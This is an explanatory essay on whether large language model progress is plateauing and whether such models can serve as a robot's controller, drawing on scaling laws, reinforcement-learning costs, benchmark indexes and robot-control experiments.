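# Whether language models are nearing a plateau, and whether one can serve as a robot's brain

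## The two questions, and how a robot is controlled

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict how a piece of text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, and current models also take in images and operate software. People disagree about whether the capabilities of LLMs are reaching a plateau. They also disagree about whether an LLM can serve as the "brain" of a physical robot, since LLMs sometimes hallucinate (produce confident falsehoods), give different answers to the same input and take seconds to reply.

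People tend to argue the two questions together because robots still do badly at ordinary work. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* gives untangling cables and chopping vegetables as examples of simple tasks that defeat them. Whether these failures look permanent or temporary depends on whether language models keep improving. Some writers also suspect that the two problems have a common cause. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language*, recalls that Helen Keller, the deaf and blind author, learned the word "water" while water ran over her hand. Thorbecke argues that a model that learns from text cannot tie a word to a sensation in this way, but grants that LLMs have turned out better grounded than their critics expected. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, in the AI newsletter Transformer, says that LLMs have absorbed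 every book on driving and still cannot drive. However, the newsletter Understanding Robots mentions a demonstration in which GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI released in September 2026, drove a car in a parking lot, though one demonstration doesn't show how often the model would fail.

Robots could get better even if language models stopped improving, because a robot's performance depends on much besides the model. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues tested twelve LLMs on simulated and real robots for Anthropic, which developed several of the models. In one simulated test, they gave the models a cursor to move over the gripper camera's image, and the cursor returned the name and distance of whatever was under it. With no change to the model, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

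Progress in the models doesn't guarantee progress in robots either. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that AI capability "is not plateauing" and that robots succeed in only 12% of household tasks. The 12% figure covers robots in general, whatever software runs them, and predates the experiments of July 2026 onwards. Even so, it shows that AI capability can rise steeply while robots' performance stays low.

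Researchers in fact hold a spread of positions. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model might well both reason and move a robot. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told the same newsletter that Astra would not take over everything in robotics, being too slow and too unresponsive to sudden changes. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that scaling LLMs will not lead to human-level AI, and has founded a company to build world models, networks that predict what will happen after an action. The combinations look like this:

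| | An LLM can run a robot reliably | An LLM cannot run a robot reliably |
|---|---|---|
| **LLMs keep improving** | Later models take over even the fine movements, as Zhang thinks possible | Scores in mathematics and code climb, while slowness keeps LLMs from controlling robots, which is Shen's worry |
| **LLMs level off** | Capability stops at a level that is good enough for planning, and engineers improve the tools and the trained skills around it | Robots need a different kind of system, such as LeCun's world models |

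The usual argument leaves out the lower left cell. An LLM that never improved again could still become a better robot brain if it ran faster or if the software beneath it became more skilful.

### What a language model does

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, so the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step: p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂), and so on. The software usually picks partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

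Developers train the network in stages. In pretraining, they show it text, compare its predictions with the token that came next, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) to make the right token more likely. GPT-3, which OpenAI finished in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts problems, a checker scores each result, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely.

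This works only where somebody can supply a score. According to a passage that Willison (2025) posted on his weblog in April, that had until recently meant mathematics, logic and code, with factual question answering added later. A computer can check a program in moments, but checking whether a plate sits safely on a stove takes a sensor, a simulator or a person watching.

Developers freeze the parameters when training ends, so a robot may drop the same cup every day for a week and the network won't change unless someone records the failures and retrains it. Within one session, the only new information the model has is the text and pictures it is given.

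Another network turns an image into lists of numbers that the LLM processes alongside the words, so a prompt can include a camera frame. The LLM still outputs a string of tokens, and a robot can act on it only because other software, the harness, interprets the string as an instruction, a program or a set of coordinates.

### What a plateau would be

In the simplest sense, a plateau means that test scores stop rising. Scores can also level off because models are near the top of a test, even if the models are still improving. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the AI Index chapter on test results, describes evaluations that were designed to last for years but that models saturated in months. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the best result rose from about 60% of the human baseline to nearly 100% in a year, leaving little to gain. Scores that stopped rising on a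 test with room for improvement would be better evidence of a plateau. Reading analogue clocks is one such test, on which the best model scored 50.1% and people scored 90.1%.

Scores may also keep rising while the cost of raising them grows much faster. In an older example from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written computer programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. A billion dollars would raise it only to about 80%, and a trillion only to 90%. CSET added that record pass rates already exceeded those numbers, because users had found more inventive ways of applying existing models. A cost curve like this holds only while the method of using computing power stays the same.

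In the remaining sense of a plateau, one way of training flattens while another takes over. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the era of pretraining to 2018–2023, when OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 largely by using a million times as much pretraining. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much again, and OpenAI quietly retired it. Developers have since focused on reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model. On this account, pretraining has plateaued, though the finished models may not have.

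Much of the apparent disagreement between authorities comes from mixing these senses. The AI Index reported in April 2026 that capability was not plateauing. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, recounts that in November a panel of twelve experts, convened by a sister project at the same Stanford institute, concluded that building AI with ever more data and computing power was running short of new high-quality data and had become too expensive. The index's finding was about scores, while the panel's was about one method of improving AI. The panel expected the next gains to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. More time to reason may not help robots, because Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds to reply when Berman and colleagues set them to reason at length.

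### What a controller has to do

A robot controller runs in a loop. It reads the cameras and joint sensors, chooses a movement, sends it to the motors, and then checks the result. Checking matters as much as choosing the movement, because plates slip and grippers close a centimetre short. A policy is any rule or network that maps what a robot senses to what it does next.

How often the control loop must run depends on the robot's body. An arm bolted to a table can wait between movements, though Understanding AI puts the ideal for smooth motion at about 50 instructions a second. A legged robot falls over if it waits. Berman and colleagues estimated that it needs about 83 decisions a second, which is 200 to 400 times the 0.2 to 0.4 that current models deliver without extended reasoning. To test direct control of legged robots, they had to pause the simulation while the model produced each command.

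Roboticists long wrote controllers by hand, using equations for the robot's geometry and contact forces. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, grants that such models work in controlled settings but calls them difficult and error-prone to derive for varied ones. The alternative is to learn the controller, called a policy, from a person who demonstrates a task many times, often by steering the robot remotely. A network learns which action goes with which observation. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) stresses that this produces a mapping from situations to actions rather than a recording of one movement. Diffusion Policy, a well-known design, generates a short trajectory, carries out part of it, takes a new observation and generates again. This corrects small errors within a skill. But if the robot has picked up the wrong plate, something has to choose a different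 skill or change the order of the steps, and an LLM is a natural candidate for that.

### Putting a plate on a stove

How hard it is for an LLM to control a robot depends on the control interface, the level at which it gives commands. Berman and colleagues used a Franka Panda, a seven-joint arm, on LIBERO, a set of simulated kitchen tasks such as "Put the plate on the stove." The arm has to reach the right object, line up the gripper, grasp, carry and let go, and a mistake at any stage can ruin the attempt.

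At the lowest level, the LLM would set the force at each joint. It would send seven numbers many times a second to hold the arm up against gravity and, once the plate left the counter, to support the plate's weight as well. None of those numbers would represent a plate or a stove. Berman and colleagues tried this on pendulums and legged machines, where models mostly failed, but not on the kitchen tasks.

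One level up, the LLM's output specifies where the gripper should go. A command in the LIBERO tests also has seven numbers, but here three are for movement in space, three for rotation, and one for opening or closing the fingers. Other software must turn the desired gripper position into joint angles, and the standard method is inverse kinematics. The forward problem is easy, because geometry gives the gripper's position and orientation x from the joint angles q, as x = f(q). The inverse problem is to find a q for which f(q) equals the desired x. Position and orientation take six numbers and the Panda has seven joints, so there are usually infinitely many solutions (the elbow can swing while the hand stays still), but there are none for a point out of reach.

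A common method of inverse kinematics works in small steps. It uses the Jacobian J, a matrix of how far a slight turn of each joint moves the gripper, to compute the change in joint angles as Δq = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λ²I)⁻¹Δx. Here Δx is the remaining error, and the small number λ keeps the joints from moving too fast when the arm is almost straight. Researchers are still working on the problem; *PolicyIK* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to it to seek higher precision. With inverse kinematics, the LLM doesn't have to work out the arm's geometry, but it still has to find the plate. In the LIBERO tests, the models received camera images and force readings after each movement, but not the coordinates of any object. The best of them, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks.

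The LLM can instead write a program. For the plate, the code might locate the rim in the camera image, lower the gripper until the force sensor registers contact, close the fingers, lift, and move to the burner. The program runs at the computer's speed, and the LLM is not called again until the attempt is over, when it reads the result and revises the program. This removes most of the delay but brings back the weakness of hand-written controllers, since a program can handle only the situations its author foresaw.

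At the highest level, the LLM passes on an instruction in words, and a trained policy controls the robot's movements. The policy is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a vision-capable language model trained further on robot data, such as Google's RT-2 from 2023. Understanding Robots reports that a VLA named MolmoAct scored 86% on the LIBERO benchmark by itself. So a "robot run by an LLM" may get almost all of its skill from another network.

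### What "brain" can mean

In an early survey, *Large Language Models for Robotics*, Zeng, Gan and colleagues (2023) wrote that the LLM "serves as a robotics brain". The phrase covers at least four jobs.

- A planner breaks a request into steps and leaves each step to a trained skill. The usual starting point is SayCan, a Google system that Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, tried on 101 spoken-style requests such as "bring me a fruit". For every skill on a fixed list, the LLM estimated how likely that skill was to be a useful next step, a separately trained value function estimated how likely it was to succeed from where the robot stood, and the robot ran the skill with the highest product of the two. In the mock kitchen where its skills had trained, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of the requests and carried out 74%; in a real kitchen the figures were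 81% and 60%, so that the planning held up better than the hands did.

- A supervisor watches another policy and steps in. Berman and colleagues had MolmoAct propose each movement, which the LLM could accept, edit or replace. On the familiar LIBERO tasks every LLM they tried did worse than MolmoAct left alone, because it interfered with sound proposals. On three new tasks, none of which MolmoAct could complete, a few of the LLMs added something.

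- An author of control code does its thinking before the robot moves. The same job can include setting up the training of a new policy: Berman and colleagues also let models write the reward function, choose the network and run the reinforcement learning themselves, within a limit of four hours for legged robots.

- A direct controller chooses every movement itself, with no trained robot policy in between. Astra drew attention in September 2026 because it could do this with an arm, specifying the positions for the gripper, although it paused for seconds at a time to work out the next one.

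The jobs differ in which part of the system detects a problem. If the plate starts to slide while a planner is in charge, the trained skill beneath it takes in new observations as it moves and may tighten the grip before the planner receives any information about the slip. A direct controller has no such layer beneath it, so it must detect the slip from its next image.

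## The view that language models are nearing a plateau

Some people who expect a plateau argue that each improvement in language models costs far more than the one before. Others argue that developers are running short of text, chips or money, and still others that the method will stop short of human ability however much anyone spends on it. Hardly any of them claim that language models have already stopped improving.

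### What ten times the computing power buys

During pretraining, developers track a model's loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they added computing power, or compute. When they divided the compute well between a larger model and more text, the curve was

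L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the compute and C₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11% (it multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89). At 1,000 petaflop-days the formula gives a loss of 1.88, which means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 15% (as a geometric average). At 10,000 petaflop-days the loss is 1.68 and the probability 19%, and at 100,000 they are 1.50 and 22%. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by slightly less. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, made this point on the 80,000 Hours podcast and called it a "pretty bad scaling relationship".

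The exponent in OpenAI's experiments is typical. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds about 0.05 in nearly every study that fits a curve of this form. But this form leaves out the loss that even a perfect model would have, because the next word can't always be predicted. The curve has to flatten towards that floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore writes the law as L = L∞ + A·C^−α, where L∞ is the floor, and treats it as a local description, since the slope can differ from one range of compute to another. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the floor can make the exponent look less than half its true size.

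The improvement looks larger when measured against the floor. If the floor were 1.0, a figure used here only for illustration, the step from 1.88 to 1.68 would close 23% of the gap that any model could close, compared with 11% if the floor were zero. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance to the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that a small decrease in it could bring a significant improvement in quality.

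Kaplan and colleagues also left open whether a lower loss brings better results on tasks that people care about. Their formula predicts how well a model guesses text, not whether the next model will prove a theorem or find a plate in a camera image. They pointed out that ability can change abruptly even while loss falls smoothly. So the law supports a plateau in the sense that further reductions in loss become more expensive. It doesn't show that test scores will level off, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

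Kaplan and colleagues guessed that the curve would end very roughly at 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They conjectured that a model of that size would have extracted all the reliable information in written language. Developers have since gone beyond that amount of compute. Ord puts recent pretraining at around 10²⁵ operations, or about 116,000 petaflop-days. The curve held as far as GPT-4, whose final loss OpenAI predicted accurately from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

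Anyone relying on this arithmetic alone would have expected pretraining runs in 2025 and 2026 to keep lowering the loss at the predicted rate, but users to find each larger model only a little better than the last and developers to become less willing to pay for the next. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon withdrew, would then be typical.

### Text, chips and reinforcement learning

The compute curve holds only while there is enough text to train on. Kaplan and colleagues found that when the stock of text is fixed, the loss depends on the number of tokens D as D^−0.095, so doubling the text lowers the loss by about 6%. They also found that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text to avoid overfitting, which means learning the quirks of the training text rather than patterns that carry over to new text. Text is harder to increase than computing power, because companies can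 order more chips while people write at roughly the speed they always did. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord says that a new year of books and scientific papers adds little to the existing stock. If a year's writing hypothetically enlarged the usable stock by 5%, the loss would fall by less than half a percent.

Late in 2024 this shortage seemed to be slowing progress. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that models trained partly on machine-written text were starting to resemble their predecessors too closely. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same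 ceiling".

Ord, in *The Scaling Series*, a set of essays on the economics of AI, says a lack of high-quality text may be a reason for the modest gains. He adds that the scaling laws might still hold, meaning that models would keep improving if developers had enough data and compute.

People who concluded from these reports that progress was ending had overlooked o1, which OpenAI had already made public in September 2024. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Its successors o3 and GPT-5 came out in 2025, and Ord himself describes the improvements in mathematics and software engineering as dramatic.

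Ord himself argues that the replacement will run out too. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which he wrote in November 2025, starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students. In one, a hundredfold increase in inference compute, the compute o1 used to answer each question, raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. In the other, a hundredfold increase in the compute spent on reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to about 66%. The second line is half as steep, and because the compute axis is logarithmic, the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten. Reinforcement learning therefore needs 10,000 times the compute to match what inference achieves with 100 times.

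Ord checked this against a later chart, in which OpenAI's models rose from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. He then compared both with pretraining, using earlier estimates that 1,000 times the inference compute has about the same effect as 100 times the training compute.

| Where the compute goes | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% on AIME | Increase needed to match one step such as GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
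|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | no figure | 100 times |
| Inference | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Developers could at first scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute, because they began with so little of it. If o1's reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, ten times as much would raise the total by only about a tenth. In July 2025, xAI indicated that its model Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, ten times more reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. A millionfold increase would take five new data centres for every chip in the one that trained Grok 4, and five years of the world's electricity. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before further reinforcement learning required large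 increases in total compute.

Companies could still scale up inference, but they pay for training once and for inference every time someone asks a question. Ord also thinks more inference gives a model more time rather than more intelligence.

The research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, replied to Ord in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*. The paper accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer reasoning but disputes both of Ord's conclusions about cost. Companies train smaller models to imitate larger ones, and hardware and software improve, so the price of reaching any given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December, which made it about three times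 cheaper. Epoch AI also thinks the 10,000-fold figure is based on thin data, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its chart, and because a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope at smaller scales.

The objection about thin data damages Ord's forecast more than the one about falling prices. Falling prices help people who can wait a year for today's best performance, but his forecast concerns the best performance available, and the company that wants it first still pays full price. If the slope of the reinforcement-learning curve depends on the algorithm, however, researchers could make it steeper, and his estimate of a million would fall quickly.

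Chips and power set further limits. Ord says in the July interview that compute grew so fast partly because companies diverted existing chip production to AI, which they can do only once, and that new factories take time to build. EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* (2025) cites an International Energy Agency forecast that AI data processing in the United States may use more electricity within five years than all traditional energy-intensive manufacturing sectors combined.

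In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought developers could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it cost as much as pretraining, and tenfold again after that. He also expected scores to keep rising on tests that don't account for cost, because companies would spend more on inference. Because he predicted rising scores, his forecast is hard to test in 2026. Evidence for it would be that the best results were taking steeply more compute per task, and that gains were largest where a computer can check the answer. Comparable gains in skills without an automatic check, or new records at a steady cost per task, would be evidence against it.

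Ord expects the uncheckable skills to lag because reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts. He says in the interview that an AI that learned to run a café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. His overall forecast is still wide. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, but he says he can't exclude it arriving within nine months. By transformative AI he means systems that could take over the world and that at least double the pace of science.

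### Whether scaling leads to human-level ability

LeCun, Marcus and Sutskever argue that making the present kind of model larger will not produce a mind like a person's, even with unlimited text and chips. Transformer acknowledges that there is little hard evidence for this so far and that scaling continues to work, and describes the doubt as closer to a hunch about how crude the method is. The three are often quoted together, but they disagree about what is wrong.

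LeCun objects to what the network learns. According to Transformer, he had rejected scaling alone as a route to human-level AI before he left Meta in 2025. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still did not consider LLMs a viable path. He thinks a machine should learn to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next, rather than the next word, and should learn from the results of its own actions. His company's world models are based on that idea.

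The Transformer article uses learning to drive to illustrate the gap. Its author passed a driving test after about 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles and still make baffling mistakes. But Waymo's system is not an LLM, so the comparison is at most evidence of a weakness in present machine learning in general, including the kind that learns from its own experience.

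LeCun could be right even if LLMs write better software every month. If he is, models in 2026 would pass examinations but need vast numbers of examples to learn a practical skill, and they would predict badly what happens when somebody pushes, tilts or drops an object. Robots are therefore a fairer test of his view than mathematics.

Sutskever says much less about the limits of LLMs. He divides recent history into an age of research up to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and thinks the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". During the age of scaling, companies had a recipe and could improve their models by buying more of each ingredient. He thinks they now have to find out what is worth scaling, but he does not say that progress will end. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has far less money than OpenAI or Google, so he would benefit if ideas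 mattered more than data centres, though his earlier work did much to prove the value of scale. His view would be supported if researchers could trace a run of improvements to new ways of training, with size alone adding little. The switch to reinforcement learning fits this pattern, although companies began scaling it as soon as it worked.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, is the most critical of existing models. He argued in *Deep learning is hitting a wall* (March 2022) that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably has, and that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he wrote that pure scaling had failed. His main example was Grok 3, which used 15 times the compute of Grok 2. It confidently told him about an earthquake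 in Billings, Montana, that never happened, and could not correctly label the basic parts of a bicycle.

Marcus accepted that extra reasoning time would help for a while on some problems. He noted that companies demonstrated it almost entirely on mathematics and code, where they can generate large amounts of verified training data, and doubted that it would carry over to the open-ended real world. Ord reached much the same conclusion from the cost of training. Marcus, though, was criticizing unreliability rather than cost or the pace of progress, and he wrote before o3 and GPT-5 came out.

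His view is also the easiest of the three to check, because he named specific failures. He predicted that the best models of late 2026 would still invent facts about as readily as those of early 2025, and would still make mistakes with simple pictures, however well they did at mathematics. He granted that scaling "may be part of the solution" and called for investment in new ideas, so he and Sutskever largely agree on what to do next. Unlike Sutskever, though, he called the existing systems a misguided investment.

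## The view that language models are still improving quickly

People who think language models are still improving quickly rely mostly on record scores and on the growing number of tests that have become too easy for the best models. For example, when Marcus wrote early in 2025 that pure scaling had failed, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was about 143, for OpenAI's o1. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 174.

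### How Epoch builds its index

Because single tests saturate, the index combines many of them. For each one, Epoch AI fits a logistic curve, which has the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(E − d)))

where E is the model's index value, d is the difficulty of the test (the value at which a model would score 50%) and k is the steepness of the curve. Epoch AI infers the difficulties statistically from models that took overlapping sets of tests, so nobody has to decide by hand that one test is harder than another. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The scale has no maximum.

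On such a curve, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given test by the same factor. If the index rises in a straight line over time, the odds therefore grow exponentially.

The best score has risen very steadily. Epoch AI finds that it has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length. Extending that rate from GPT-5 gives about 168 for November 2026, and Fable 5.2 is some six points above that. Most of the leading models' scores have a 90% interval of about three points either side, and Epoch sometimes revises them. For example, it put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in one comparison and at 166 in October. Six points is therefore more than the usual noise, but one model isn't enough to show that the trend has steepened.

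An average also hides differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra took first place on the index in September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that its lead came from mathematics, where it scored 170. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

Other organisations also measured improvements in autumn 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis placed GPT-6.2 Astra second on its own index, behind Fable 5.2 and five points above GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the new models on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design and law. They found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it was weak at software engineering. They called Google's Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement but overrated.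 The newsletter writer thezvi says in *AI #196* that feedback on Neon has been remarkably positive.

### What reinforcement learning added

Pretraining alone did not produce this rise. According to Epoch AI, models that answered without reasoning at length gained only 6 points a year over roughly the period when the leading developers still relied on them to compete.

Longer reasoning helps because the network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to give the product of two long numbers immediately, it gets very few passes in which to work it out. If it writes down the partial products first, it gets hundreds, and a later step can correct an earlier one. When reinforcement learning trains a model on such chains of steps, the change in the parameters θ is, in the simplest form, proportional to

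(R − b) ∇ log p(chain)

Here R is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't, b is the average reward, and ∇ log p(chain) is the direction that makes the chain more likely. Suppose a model attempts a problem ten times and gets it right twice, so b is 0.2. Each successful chain gets a weight of +0.8 and each failed one a weight of −0.2, which makes the two successful chains more likely and the eight failed ones slightly less likely.

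The Chinese developer DeepSeek ran something close to a controlled experiment when it made its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained network behind an earlier model, V3. In Epoch's table, V3 scores 133.1 and R1, which came out 25 days later, scores 139.7. Their 90% intervals don't overlap. DeepSeek gained 6.6 points with the same pretraining, more than models without long reasoning had been gaining in a year. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's expensive attempt at more pretraining, scored 137.6, five points below o1, which was already two months old.

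Epoch AI also estimates that progress on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and says that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But the reasoning model o1 appeared five months later, so either the estimated date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

Pretraining is still contributing, though. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to bets on pretraining as well as reinforcement learning. thezvi reports that in November OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its pretrained models has improved over the years. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among. It would be about 6.6 and 4.5 at the losses of 1.88 and 1.50 that Kaplan's formula gave for 1,000 and 100,000 petaflop-days. OpenAI asked other developers to publish the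 same measure. If they did, outsiders could check directly whether pretraining has flattened, which they now have to infer from finished models.

### How a saturated test imitates a plateau

Epoch AI notes that a test with a steep curve is likely to saturate quickly. To show why this matters, the table below lists the scores that five leading models would get, based on their index values, on two invented tests. Both tests have k = 0.4, but the easier one has a difficulty of 145 and the harder one 165.

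| Model | Release | Index | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 88% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 99.9% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 100% | 97% |

The index rose by 24 points in the fifteen months after August 2025, but the easier test alone would make progress look like it had plateaued, because its scores rose steeply until that month and then by only 12 points. The harder test alone would be just as misleading, because it would show almost no progress until 2026 and then a sudden leap.

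FrontierMath Tier 4 has gone through the same cycle. Epoch built FrontierMath from mathematicians' unpublished problems, whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 contains the hardest ones. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives scores of below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 (which Anthropic released in November 2025), about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98%, so Fable 5.2 can beat that score by at most two points, however good it is at mathematics.

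Mathematics still has unsolved problems on which to test models. thezvi reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Results like this are hard to reconcile with a general plateau. They also come from the kind of work where Ord expected reinforcement learning to do best, because the checking is automatic.

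Some tests still have room for higher scores. On FrontierSWE v2, a test of long programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 56.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. In the strategy video game Slay the Spire, the best models went from struggling to win to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty in six months, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

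### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The test puts a model into unfamiliar, abstract puzzle environments and compares how many actions the model takes with how many people take. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% by the foundation's count. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30%.

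GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.9% in September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that Astra used the "Provider Adapter" harness, which rival developers can't use. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's neutral Standard harness.

The 37-point gap comes from the software, since the model was the same. For tracking models over time, 62.7% is the right figure, and critics were right to object to the headline number. But even the lower score is twice the best model's score in July. The higher score shows what OpenAI can get out of Astra with its own tools, much as a cursor on the camera image multiplied Claude Mythos Preview's success in the simulated kitchen.

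The foundation adds that saturating the test doesn't prove general intelligence, because its puzzles are closed and deterministic. In a deterministic puzzle the same action always has the same effect, which isn't guaranteed when a robot grips an object.

### Task length, and Naam's objection

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. It then fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

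In METR's January 2026 table, the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR later lowered recent values by up to 20%.

To find the crossing point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Once a model completes nearly all of them, the crossing point lies beyond the longest tasks in the set, and METR has to extrapolate. This happened in the spring of 2026, when METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were improving fast and getting harder to measure. The missing readings are not evidence of a slowdown, but without them nobody can use METR's chart to show that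 the newest models are still on the old curve.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the chart was misleading even while it worked. Benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, and he thinks real work is far messier. His main evidence is OpenAI's data on the versions of its models that carry out research tasks inside the company. The length of task these agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. In September he had read OpenAI's earlier figures as flat.

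OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Both descriptions can be true, because they refer to different points on the curve relating success to task length. If that curve is logistic, as METR assumes, and the tasks in each group cluster around the middle of its range, the figures imply that the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon would have grown only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, because each month has only two data points and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. Still, they show how agents can become much better at long tasks while hardly becoming more dependable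 on short ones.

Naam's objection is therefore partly right, but it doesn't support a plateau. On this estimate, progress on real research is slower than the 89-day doubling time METR measured, and it has done little to make the work reliable enough for people to stop checking it. Success rates also vary widely around the averages. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users.

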